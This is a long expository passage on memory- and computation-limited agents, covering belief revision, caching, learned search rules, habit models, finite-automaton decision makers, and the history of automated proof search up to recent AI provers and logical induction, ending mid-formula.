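An ideal agent uses everything it has observed. But an agent that kept every observation and conclusion would need more and more memory, and more and more time to search it. A limited agent therefore throws most of this information away and acts on what is left, so it can depart from the ideal even when it has plenty of time to think. For example, a driver who hears that a bridge is closed may forget and drive there anyway.

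### Beliefs that outlast their reasons

A person who believes that it is raining could infer "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", "it is raining or the moon is made of chalk", and so on without end. The philosopher Gilbert Harman thought it would be foolish to store such conclusions. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes his principle of clutter avoidance: "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". Harman used it to argue against the view that people ought to believe everything that follows from what they already believe.

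The principle applies only to explicit beliefs, which the mind stores. Someone who has never compared 4,017 with 12 still believes implicitly that 4,017 is larger, since she would see it at once if asked. Harman (1984) points out that even many implicit beliefs need not produce clutter.

Harman also thought that people neither can nor should keep track of their reasons for most beliefs. Someone may remember for years that a restaurant is bad but forget that she heard it from a critic. If she later learns that the critic had never eaten there, she cannot tell that her belief depended on him, so she keeps it. An ideal agent with no other evidence about the restaurant would drop the belief.

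There is some evidence that people behave this way. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes experiments in which people rarely remembered the reasons for their beliefs, and often kept a belief after its original evidence had been discredited. In a 1975 study, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard told students that they were good or bad at telling real suicide notes from invented ones, then explained that the scores were fictitious. Students who had received good scores still rated their ability higher than those who had received bad ones. Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation, because the students had only recently received the scores. They may have thought of other reasons for their supposed ability before the correction, which did not address those reasons.

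It can be sensible for an agent to discard the reasons for its beliefs. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors argued that the burden of keeping track of them far outweighs the benefit, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Suppose that recording the source of a belief uses 1 unit of resources, that one source in 100 turns out to be worthless, and that continuing to hold a belief from a worthless source loses the agent 20 units. The record then saves 0.2 units on average, less than the 1 unit it uses, so it isn't worth making. If the mistaken belief lost the agent 500 units, as it might for a doctor, the record would save 5 units on average and be worth making.

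Doyle had written a program, which he called a reason maintenance system, that stores each belief together with the beliefs that support it. If the report of the closed bridge turns out to be false, the program removes "the bridge is closed", and then removes "the ring road is quickest" unless something else supports it. Doyle objected that Gärdenfors had never calculated the costs. When the reasons are simple, the time for an update grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and usually much more slowly. It can grow exponentially if some reasons also depend on the absence of another belief.

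Gärdenfors preferred to rank beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then gives up the belief about the rain. Whether it should also give up the belief about the hat depends on whether rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing it, so the ranking has to reflect that connection. Doyle argued that a ranking with as much information as the agent's reasons for its beliefs should take about as much computation to update.

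Doyle accepted that his system describes people poorly, so his reply mainly shows that an artificial agent may have enough storage to keep its reasons. Even then, it may not use them. A later system he developed with Michael Wellman consults its stored reasons only when convenient, so it can keep a belief after the reason for it has failed.

### When a stored answer is worth keeping

Caching means storing the result of a computation so that the agent can look it up later. The Held–Karp method, for example, caches the length of the best route for each partial trip. Caching is worthwhile when

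$$n\,s > C + m\,\ell$$

where *n* is the expected number of reuses, *s* is the computation that each reuse saves, *C* is the cost of storing the answer, *m* is the number of times the agent searches for it, and ℓ is the cost of each search. Usually *m* is larger than *n*, because the agent has to search before it knows whether it has a suitable answer.

Suppose the driver's phone takes 240 seconds to plan a route and 5 seconds to store one. On each of the next 100 mornings, it spends 2 seconds checking whether the stored route fits the day's deliveries. If the route fits on ten of those days, the phone saves 2,400 seconds of planning and spends 205 on storing and checking. If the chance of a fit is only one in 200 each day, the expected saving is 120 seconds, which is less than 205, so the phone should discard the route. Harman's trivialities aren't worth storing either, because working them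 out takes hardly longer than looking them up.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, builds this kind of comparison into a theory of work-bounded agents, which pursue a goal with a limited amount of computational work. Everything the agent does counts as work, including reading its observations, choosing what to compute and storing the results. It can retain programs, data and unfinished computations from one task to the next. Sunehag judges a stored item by comparing complete plans for the tasks ahead, with and without it. In the simplest case, the item costs *C* to build and κ per task to keep, and it saves Δ on every task. Over *H* tasks it is worth having if

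$$H(\Delta - \kappa) > C$$

An item that takes 100 units to build and 1 unit per task to keep, but saves 5 units per task, is worth building if the agent expects more than 25 tasks.

If the agent uses the item less and less often, keeping it eventually becomes a mistake. Suppose the item is useful only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 1,000 tasks, the agent has spent resources storing it throughout but has used it only ten times. An agent that forgets something it once found useful may therefore be managing its memory well. Sunehag's comparison also allows for an agent that does more work than today's task requires because it is building something for later. An observer who saw only today's task might think the agent was wasting effort or had some other goal.

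Sometimes an agent can store a short method in place of many answers. One of Sunehag's examples is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But the starting values of the cells in between cancel out, so the answer is the sum of that cell's starting value and the starting value of the cell 1,024 places to its right. An agent that has stored this fact needs to read along the row only once, although discovering the fact may take a lot of work.

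### The planner that learned too many rules

Computer scientists building programs that learn from experience found that searching stored knowledge can take a lot of computation. In *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, Steven Minton (1985) warned that a program that saves its plans risks being overwhelmed by them. His program MORRIS saved a piece of a plan only if it used the piece often or the piece helped with a difficult subproblem. In the break-even rule, these criteria correspond to a large number of reuses and a large saving per reuse.

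Minton's next project was PRODIGY, a planner that could work out, for example, how a robot should move between rooms. After solving a problem, it learned rules for searching more efficiently, such as a rule to reject a choice that was bound to fail. It then had to test its rules against the current situation at every step of a search, even when they didn't apply. As the rules accumulated, testing them could take more time than the rules saved, making the planner slower than before it learned anything. Researchers call this the utility problem.

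Suppose a planner without rules examines 1,000 situations at 1 millisecond each, which takes 1 second. Ten good rules reduce this to 200 situations, but testing each rule adds 0.1 milliseconds per situation. Each situation now takes 2 milliseconds, so the search takes 0.4 seconds. Another 90 rules reduce the number of situations to 150, but each one now takes 11 milliseconds, so the search takes 1.65 seconds.

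Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) state in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* that, to avoid this, the total benefit of applying a rule must exceed the total processing needed to test whether it applies. PRODIGY therefore estimated how much search each rule saved, and discarded the rule if testing it took more processing than that. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), which assesses Minton's 1988 book on PRODIGY, reports that the planner typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With these it solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, which was close to its speed with hand-written rules. Minton tested it on several hundred problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling work in a workshop.

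Zito-Wolf was less sure how the gains would extend to harder problems. A rule that removes options at every step should help more as the search gets longer, but the results did not clearly show this. The estimates of each rule's value could also be wrong, because several redundant rules might share the credit for one saving, making a good rule look poor.

Later researchers tried to limit the computation needed to use learned rules. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* presents a learning method for a problem-solving program called Soar. Using a rule learned this way provably takes no more computation than the problem solving that the rule replaces.

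Stored answers can also make an agent's choices worse. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, describe how a program that uses a stored solution may miss a better one that it would have found without learning. For example, a driver who has saved a 12 km route to the hospital may keep using it on a day when a new search would find a 9 km one.

### Habits as cached values

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan used the idea of caching to explain habits. In the standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Once it has learned, the experimenters make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with a drug that makes the rat ill. They then let the rat press the lever again, but give it no food. After moderate training, the rat presses much less than before. After long training, it often keeps pressing even though it no longer wants the food.

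In Daw and colleagues' model, the brain can value an action in two ways. It can work forward from the action to its likely outcome and consider what that outcome is worth now. This responds immediately when the food loses its value, but it takes a lot of computation when the outcome is many steps away. The brain can also store a single number for each action and adjust it a little after each experience:

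$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here *Q* is the stored value, *r* is the reward the animal has just received, and α determines how much one experience changes *Q*. Looking up *Q* takes almost no computation. But *Q* does not record that the reward was food, so it stays the same when the food becomes worthless.

Suppose the lever's stored value is 10, α is 0.1, and pressing takes effort worth 2. Each press without a reward reduces the stored value by a tenth, so the value falls below 2 after 16 presses. An ideal agent would not press once the food had become worthless.

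Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever of two estimates is more reliable, the stored value or the one it calculates by working forward. The stored value needs many trials to become accurate. Working forward makes better use of a small amount of experience, but it also has errors, partly because the brain has to cut the calculation short. The proposal would explain why habits take over only after long training.

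A cached value is like the belief about the restaurant in that the agent has kept a conclusion but lost what it was based on. A stored rule of conduct can also outlast its purpose. Someone who saw only the rat pressing the lever might conclude that it still wanted the food, but could check by offering it some.

### Agents with only a few memory states

Some theorists study memory limits by modelling the agent as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no memory beyond which state it is in. Each observation can move the agent to another state, and its action depends only on its current state. An agent with two states can remember one yes-or-no fact, and an agent that counts from 0 to 100 needs 101 states.

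Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe a problem that the economist Andrea Wilson analysed using agents with limited memory. A juror must eventually decide whether a defendant is innocent or guilty. She receives a series of unreliable signals, and after each one there is a small chance that she has to decide immediately. With unlimited memory, she would count the signals of each kind. Wilson found that when the series is likely to be long, the best automaton with *N* memory states ignores every signal except the strongest one for each side. Its states form a line from "innocent" to "guilty", and these two signals move it along the line. Once it reaches either end, it very rarely moves back.

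To see why this reluctance helps, suppose there are five states and each signal is right 70% of the time. A simple automaton moves one state towards guilt or innocence with every signal, and guesses if it is in the middle when it has to decide. In the long run it is right 88% of the time. If it instead leaves an end state on only one in every 100 contrary signals, it is right 97% of the time, because misleading signals rarely dislodge it from the correct end.

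But an automaton that reaches the wrong end early needs an average of about 250 signals to reach the right one. If it starts in the middle and has to decide after only 20 signals, the reluctant version is right about 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the simple version. Strong first impressions therefore help only an agent that expects to collect evidence for a long time.

The order of the evidence also affects these automata, although it would not affect an agent that could count every signal. Suppose both versions start in the middle and receive three signs of innocence followed by three signs of guilt. The reluctant version will probably still be at the innocent end. The simple version ends up on the guilty side of the middle, because it reached the end of the line after two signs of innocence and could not record the third. A memory limit can therefore make an agent give too much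 weight to either early or late evidence, depending on its program.

Wilson's model also reproduces belief polarisation, in which people who see the same evidence move further apart. If the five states are numbered from 0 (innocent) to 4 (guilty), one juror might start in state 1 and another in state 2. An early sign of innocence moves them to states 0 and 1. When later evidence points mostly towards guilt, the first juror probably stays in state 0, because it is an extreme state, while the second moves to state 4. They reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence, although both are making the best use of five states.

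Halpern and colleagues obtain the same two biases from an agent that has enough memory but loses some utility with each piece of evidence it reads. It stops reading when another piece is unlikely to improve its decision enough to make up for that loss, so it ignores everything that comes later. The two explanations differ in what they predict after a very long run of contrary evidence, which would eventually move Wilson's automaton to a different state but would have no effect on an agent that had stopped reading.

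Rarely leaving the end states becomes a disadvantage when the world changes. Halpern and colleagues studied an agent that chooses repeatedly between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one worth 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Each round, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that good times turn bad or bad times turn good. The agent sees a signal about the current condition only when it takes the risky action, so it must sometimes take a risk to find out whether things have improved. Always taking the risk would earn 0 on average, and an agent that always knew the condition would earn 0.5. An automaton with two states earned more than 0.15, and one with five states earned more than 0.4.

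These automata occasionally explore, usually repeat their last action, and respond to a small number of recent signals. Halpern and colleagues note that the most successful model in a contest to predict people's choices had the same features. This is only weak evidence that limited memory explains people's choices, since many other kinds of program would also have these features.

### Guessing in proportion to the odds

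A very small memory can also produce probability matching. Suppose a light flashes on the left 75% of the time and on the right 25%, in random order, and someone has to predict each flash. Always predicting left would be correct 75% of the time, but people often predict left on only about 75% of the flashes, which makes them correct about 62.5% of the time.

When left is the correct answer 75% of the time, people tend to guess left about 75% of the time. Vul and colleagues explained this by supposing that people decide from a single mental sample. But a two-state automaton that always guesses whatever happened last would also guess left 75% of the time, and it would be right 62.5% of the time. An automaton with four states in a line, which moves one step towards whichever side was correct and guesses the side whose half it is in, would be right 70% of the time.

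An automaton with one state could always guess left and be right 75% of the time, but its designer would have to know in advance that left was more likely. If the more likely side switched every few hundred flashes, always guessing left would be right only half the time in the long run. Guessing the same side as the last flash would still be right nearly 62.5% of the time.

Researchers might be able to tell which explanation is correct by comparing each guess with the flash before it, but not by counting the left guesses. Someone who remembers only the last flash will always repeat it, while someone who guesses at random, in proportion to a settled belief about the odds, will often guess something else.

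### Cooperation between agents that cannot count

When two agents with limited memory interact, the limit can change which strategy is best for both of them. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Suppose they play *N* rounds and both know *N*. In the last round, defecting gains a point and the other player cannot retaliate, so both defect. They then have nothing to gain by cooperating in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Perfectly rational players therefore get 1 point per round when they could have had 3.

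Now suppose each player must choose a finite automaton to play the whole game. One option is a two-state automaton that cooperates until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Against this automaton, defecting before the last round gains 1 point immediately but loses at least 2 in every later round. The only profitable alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

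An automaton needs *N* states to cooperate until the last of *N* rounds and then defect. While its opponent keeps cooperating, it receives the same input every round. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same loop of states, and its last action would be one it had already taken. It must therefore be in a different state in every round. If both players' limits are between 2 and *N* − 1 states, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate in every round, because neither can do better by switching to another automaton. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so the memory limit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

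In 1985 Abraham Neyman proved that players can sustain nearly complete cooperation even with many more states than they would need to count the rounds. His theorem allows the players to choose their automata at random. For any whole number *k*, suppose that the number of rounds *N* is large enough and that each player's maximum number of states is between *N*^(1/*k*) and *N*^*k*. Then there is an equilibrium in which each player averages at least 3 − 1/*k* points per round. With *k* = 10, for example, both average at least 2.9 points, even if each may have as many as *N*¹⁰ states. Roughly speaking, the equilibrium requires each automaton to store a complicated pattern of play, which leaves it too few states to count the rounds as well.

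In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended this result by proving that the players can cooperate in equilibrium as long as their automata have fewer than exponentially many states in *N*. With exponentially many states, the players defect in every round of every equilibrium.

These theorems limit the automaton that plays the game but not the thinking a player can do to choose the best automaton, even though choosing may be much harder than playing. They also do little to explain why people cooperate in short games, since anyone can keep count of ten rounds.

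Memory limits can also prevent players from settling on any strategy. Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, study players who must commit to a sequence of moves that repeats forever. In one game, matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If both sequences repeat every 100 moves, either player could win every round by choosing each move to beat the other's move in that round, so at least one of them always has a reason to change. If one sequence repeats every 100 moves and the other every 101, each move in one meets every move in the other equally often. Neither player can then do this, and both can settle on showing heads about half the time.

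Li and Deng proved a general version of this result for two players whose sequences become very long and nearly equal in length. The players can approach an equilibrium in every finite game if the lengths always differ slightly, but in some games they cannot if the lengths are identical. Li and Deng interpret the endless changes of strategy as a form of trade between AI agents, although their model contains no goods or prices.

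## How a mathematician looks for a proof

A mathematician trying to prove a theorem has an unusually clear goal, because she knows which statement she wants to prove and can check any attempt line by line. But much of what she does is hard to explain by that goal alone. She tries small numbers, colours in diagrams, and may spend a week on a different problem. These habits make sense given the time and memory that more direct methods would take.

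A finished proof leaves out most of the search that led to it. In *Mathematics Research*, a 1976 draft, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat says that textbooks present mathematics in almost the exact opposite order to its discovery. A textbook works from axioms and definitions towards theorems, while a researcher usually starts by noticing patterns in examples, then picks a few of the most obvious as axioms and tries to derive the others from them. At every stage she has to choose among many possible next steps. Lenat believed that beauty, interest and analogy guide these choices much more than formal deduction does.

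### Listing every proof in order of length

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, a theorem already proved, or a consequence of earlier statements by a fixed rule. A simple program can check such a list. A program can therefore find the shortest proof of any provable statement by going through all possible lists in order of length, checking each one, and stopping at the first correct list that ends with the statement.

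Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with ten options at each step. There are then 10²⁰ possible lists of steps. A machine that checks a billion lists a second needs about 3,200 years to check them all, and ten times as long if the proof has one more step. Like the program that checks every trip, the machine needs very little memory. Real proof systems usually allow far more than ten options at each step, since one can often replace a variable with any expression.

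If the statement has no proof, the program never stops. The mathematician could run a second search for a disproof, but that search may never stop either. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. She couldn't tell from the search whether she was working on one of these or on a theorem with a very long proof.

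### What Pólya's methods save

In *How to Solve It* (1945) and several later books, the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya collected the methods people use to look for proofs. Each method avoids part of the search, usually at some risk of missing the answer.

The easiest saving to calculate comes from a lemma, an intermediate result on the way to a theorem. If the mathematician knows which statement the 20-step proof reaches after ten steps, she can look for a ten-step proof of that statement and then a ten-step proof from it to the theorem. The machine then has to check 2 × 10¹⁰ lists, which takes 20 seconds instead of 3,200 years. She has to guess the lemma, but even if she tries 1,000 candidates, the machine needs less than six hours. She can also store a lemma she has proved and use it in other proofs.

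With enough memory, she could avoid the guessing. In the simple case where each step turns one statement into another, she can store every statement within ten steps of the axioms, then work back from the theorem until she reaches one of them. This takes about as many steps as a search with the right lemma, but at 100 bytes per statement the list takes up a terabyte.

Working backwards can save time even without a list. In one of Pólya's examples, someone has to bring exactly six quarts of water from a river, using a four-quart pail and a nine-quart pail. There are six possible moves at each step: fill either pail, empty either pail, or pour one into the other. The shortest solution takes eight moves, so it is one of 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible sequences. Working backwards, we see that six quarts would remain in the large pail if we filled it and poured out three. We could pour out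 exactly three if the small pail already held one quart. To get one quart, we fill the large pail and pour off four quarts twice.

Working backwards works here because few situations lead to the goal in one move, while many moves lead away from the start. It may save no effort where many routes lead to the goal. A person who remembers every situation she has reached can also solve the problem forwards without much trouble. Each move leaves at least one pail full or empty, so only 26 situations can arise.

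Solving an easier related problem saves the time needed to invent a new method. Pólya asks for the diagonal of a box whose length, width and height are known. Someone who knows how to find the diagonal of a rectangle can start with the floor. If the box measures 3 by 4 by 12 metres, Pythagoras' theorem gives a floor diagonal of 5 metres. That diagonal and the height are the two shorter sides of another right-angled triangle, so the box's diagonal is 13 metres. The only new step is to notice that the theorem can be used twice.

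Analogy can take a mathematician further, because it suggests an approach for a problem that no known theorem covers. Pólya's most famous example is how Leonhard Euler found the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … in the 1730s. If a polynomial has constant term 1 and roots ±*r*₁, ±*r*₂ and so on, the coefficient of *x*² is minus the sum of the 1/*r*². Euler treated an infinite series as though it were such a polynomial:

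$$\frac{\sin x}{x} = 1 - \frac{x^2}{6} + \frac{x^4}{120} - \cdots$$

This expression is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. If the rule for polynomials still holds, then 1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + … = 1/6, and the original sum is π²/6, or about 1.6449. Euler had no proof that the rule holds for infinite series, but he had already calculated the sum to several decimal places, and π²/6 matched his result. He now knew what he had to prove, and some years later he found a sounder proof.

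Checking special cases mainly saves a mathematician from trying to prove something false. She might guess that 2ⁿ − 1 is prime whenever *n* is prime, since 3, 7, 31 and 127 are all prime. The next case, 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047, equals 23 × 89, so the guess is false. Suppose half her guesses are false, and she would spend ten hours trying to prove each false one. If ten minutes of checking small cases exposes four out of five false guesses, it saves her almost four hours per guess on average.

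### The chessboard without two corners

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them all? The philosopher Max Black published this puzzle in 1946, and in 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed it as a hard test for programs that prove theorems.

An obvious approach is to try placing the dominoes. There are 108 places where a domino could go, and about 1.1 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 31 of them. A machine that checked a billion choices a second would need about 35 billion years to check them all. It could save a lot of time by always covering the first empty square and backing up when it gets stuck, but the number of arrangements would still grow exponentially with the area of the board.

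The mathematician looks at the colours instead. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each and cannot cover the board.

A program can also settle the puzzle by storing partial results, much as the Held–Karp method does for routes. It fills the board one square at a time. How it can fill the rest of the board depends only on which of the next eight squares the dominoes already cover, and there are only 256 possible patterns. A phone can run this program in a fraction of a second. But on a board with 100 squares to a side, there could be more than 10³⁰ patterns, while the argument from colours stays the same length.

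This short cut is not available in some proof systems. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis proved in 2001 that in resolution, a common method of automatic proof, the length of even the shortest proof for this puzzle grows exponentially with the side of the board. Searching faster would therefore not help much on a large board. The short proof depends on introducing colour, which is not part of the rules for placing dominoes.

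People find this step hard too. In 1990 Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon gave volunteers the puzzle on different boards. Those with a blank grid took much longer than those whose squares were alternately labelled "bread" and "butter". Most of the effort seems to go into finding a useful description of the problem, and very little into the argument that follows.

### Patterns that stop

Checking special cases can also mislead. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. When *n* = 40, it gives 40 × 41 + 41, which equals 41 × 41 and so is not prime. Anyone who had tested only the first 40 cases would have had good reason to expect the pattern to continue.

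She could have found a failure with much less work by choosing a case that might break the rule, instead of testing 40 cases in order. When *n* = 41, all three terms are multiples of 41, so the total is too.

Testing more cases does not always expose a false conjecture. In 1919 Pólya suggested that, among the whole numbers up to any limit above 1, at least half have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Brian Haselgrove disproved this in 1958. The smallest limit for which it fails is 906,150,257, far beyond what Pólya could have checked by hand.

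### The Logic Theorist

In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched selectively for proofs. It worked on theorems of elementary logic from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. To prove a statement B, the program might look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. It could stop without finding a proof even when one existed.

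Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, report that the Logic Theorist program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. It found about half of these proofs in less than a minute each and most of the others in one to five minutes, although a few took 15 to 45 minutes. It ran on a computer that carried out about 15,000 operations a second. The best exhaustive method its designers had worked out would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to prove some of the same theorems.

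The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the Logic Theorist found a one-step proof of theorem 2.12, which states that *p* implies not-not-*p*, in about ten seconds. With only the axioms, it failed to prove the theorem. When the researchers added a single earlier theorem as a hint, it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes.

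A stored theorem might shorten the work. In *Principia*, "*p* implies *q*" is an abbreviation for "not-*p* or *q*", so theorem 2.12, "*p* implies not-not-*p*", means "not-*p* or not-not-*p*". Replacing *p* with not-*p* in an earlier theorem, "*p* or not-*p*", gives 2.12 at once. Only the program's store of theorems had changed between attempts, though someone who did not know about its memory might have thought that it had become cleverer.

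The comparison with exhaustive search made the heuristics look better than they were. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used no such heuristics and instead broke each formula into simpler parts until it was obvious whether the whole was valid. This method always gives an answer, and on a faster computer it proved more than 200 of the treatise's theorems in less than three minutes, not counting the time to read and print them. The Logic Theorist showed that selective search beats listing every proof, but a better complete method already existed for this small part of logic, though there is none for most of mathematics.

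### AM and the search for interesting ideas

Lenat's program AM looked for new concepts and conjectures but could not prove anything. It started with 115 simple ideas about sets and 250 heuristics, and had no particular theorem to find (Lenat 1976, *AM*). Its only aim was to keep the "interestingness" of its activities as high as possible. A human mathematician may use interest or elegance only to guide the search, or may come to pursue it as a goal of its own.

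One of AM's heuristics was to look for extreme cases. If an operation's results could be ranked, the program should examine the inputs that produced the highest or lowest ones. AM applied this to the operation that lists a number's divisors. It ranked the lists by length and picked out the numbers with very few divisors, which are the primes. It then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. Another heuristic was to weaken a test that hardly ever succeeded. AM found few pairs of equal sets, so it relaxed "equal" to "the same size" and built its concept of number from that.

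AM could try only a small share of its possible tasks. A draft chapter of Lenat's thesis, *Control Structure* (1976), estimates that about 4,000 tasks, such as finding examples of primes, were available at any moment, and that each took around ten seconds. A run lasted a couple of hours, long enough for only about 700 tasks, and each new concept added another 20 or so possible tasks. AM therefore kept a list of the tasks that some heuristic had suggested, with a score for each, and always did the one with the highest score.

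The score depended on the reasons for doing the task and the worth of the concept involved. AM combined the ratings of the reasons by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so ratings of 100, 100 and 200 came to about 245 rather than their sum of 400. A second weak reason therefore added less than the first. AM also used the score to decide how much time and memory to give the task. A typical task might get 20 seconds and 200 units of memory, and AM abandoned it when either ran out.

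AM stored several algorithms for some operations because no one algorithm was best for every purpose. To combine two sets, it usually used a fast algorithm that it could not inspect. When memory was short, it needed one that overwrote the original sets instead of copying them. It also had a slow, simple algorithm that it could examine and alter to make new concepts. A fast algorithm would have been no use for that purpose, so an observer who only timed AM might have mistaken the slow one for a poor choice.

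Lenat also allowed for a small program that would estimate an algorithm's speed on a particular input before AM chose it. He rarely used this feature, because most of the algorithms were already fast and the estimates would have taken more time than they saved. AM also saved memory by deleting concepts. Once it had found that every prime except 2 is odd, it could store that fact and discard "odd primes" as a separate concept.

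Judging by interestingness sometimes led AM to abandon useful ideas. AM stopped working on exponentiation because it found no obvious properties of it. It never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors either, and its progress in number theory stopped. AM generally did worse the further it moved from its original concepts. Its heuristics suited sets and simple numbers, and it could not write equally good ones for the subjects it discovered. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat later called heuristics "compiled hindsight", which helps explain why a program would have few good ones for a subject it has just begun to explore.

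Other researchers questioned how much AM had discovered. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that, despite the program's impressive performance, its techniques were obscure and this made it a poor basis for further work. The objection matters for any claim about heuristics in general, because if Lenat had chosen rules that happened to lead to concepts he already knew, AM's success would be better evidence of his knowledge than of the power of selective search.

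Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that the published account had left out some heuristics, and that many of the other difficulties were misunderstandings. They also offered a new explanation for AM's early success. AM's concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. Its heuristics were longer programs, and small changes to them usually produced nonsense. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, they therefore attributed AM's ultimate limit to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for new fields. This explanation concedes part of the criticism, because it means that much of AM's success depended on a convenient choice of language. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

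### How recent AI provers narrow the search

AI systems now learn from experience much of what Lenat had to write by hand. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network trained on millions of problems suggests a few promising next steps and estimates how much of the proof remains. The program spends most of its time on the branches where the least seems to remain. If the network cut the options at each step from ten to two, a 20-step proof would lie among about a million lists of steps instead of 10²⁰.

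For a hard problem, AlphaProof also generates many variations, often easier ones, and trains on them before returning to the original. This applies Pólya's advice about related problems on a scale no person could manage. Seed-Prover, which ByteDance introduced in 2025, makes more use of lemmas. It first tries to prove intermediate results, then keeps those it has proved for later attempts. It proved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

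Later systems have worked on much larger problems. In 2026 Anthropic asked a research version of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. All 650 ideas from the first session failed. In the second, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of small programs and drew on dozens of earlier papers. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reported that it had found a new result as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the result significant progress on a related problem.

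On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers by the next day. If each line had ten options, there would be 10¹⁷'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ lists of that length, so no machine could have found the proof by going through them, even though checking it took only about a day.

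Alpöge's account of the discovery would have been familiar to Pólya. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because a person had already ruled out most of the alternatives, it is hard to tell how well Claude would have chosen its own direction.

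### Acting on statements nobody has proved

Mathematicians often have to act before they know whether a statement is true. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be correct only if a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis held. Anyone who wanted to use the test at the time had to decide how much to trust that hypothesis. A researcher choosing which of two conjectures to work on also needs some idea of how likely each is to be true.

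Ordinary probability theory requires anyone with consistent beliefs to give every theorem a probability of 1 and every statement that contradicts the axioms a probability of 0. An ideal agent can do this because it has already worked out all the consequences of the axioms. A limited agent hasn't, so it is uncertain about some statements whose truth follows from what it knows. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty.

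Suppose someone offers a mathematician a bet on the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π. She pays £5 and receives £100 if the digit is 7. The digit is fixed, but she cannot calculate it, so she sensibly gives each possibility a 10% chance. The bet returns £10 on average, which is more than her £5 stake, so she accepts. If she takes ten such bets on different digits and wins one, she gains £50. An ideal agent would accept only the winning bet and gain £95.

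The usual argument against such probabilities is that a bookmaker could exploit them. If the mathematician charges 10p for a ticket that pays £1 when the digit is 7, a bookmaker who knows that it is 7 can buy the ticket and gain 90p without risk. But the bookmaker must first do a calculation that is beyond her. A more reasonable requirement is that nobody with similarly limited computation can exploit her for ever.

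In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned this requirement into a precise theory, which they called logical induction. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement eventually pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. Each day a separate program adds newly proved statements to a list, the market sets prices, and simple programs buy and sell shares.

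Write *P*ᵢ(φ) for the price of statement φ on day *i*, and *T*ᵢ(φ) for the number of shares that a program buys that day, with a negative number for sales. Let *W* be any assignment of 1 for true and 0 for false that fits everything proved by day *n*. If *W* turns out to be correct, the program's trades up to that day have made a profit of

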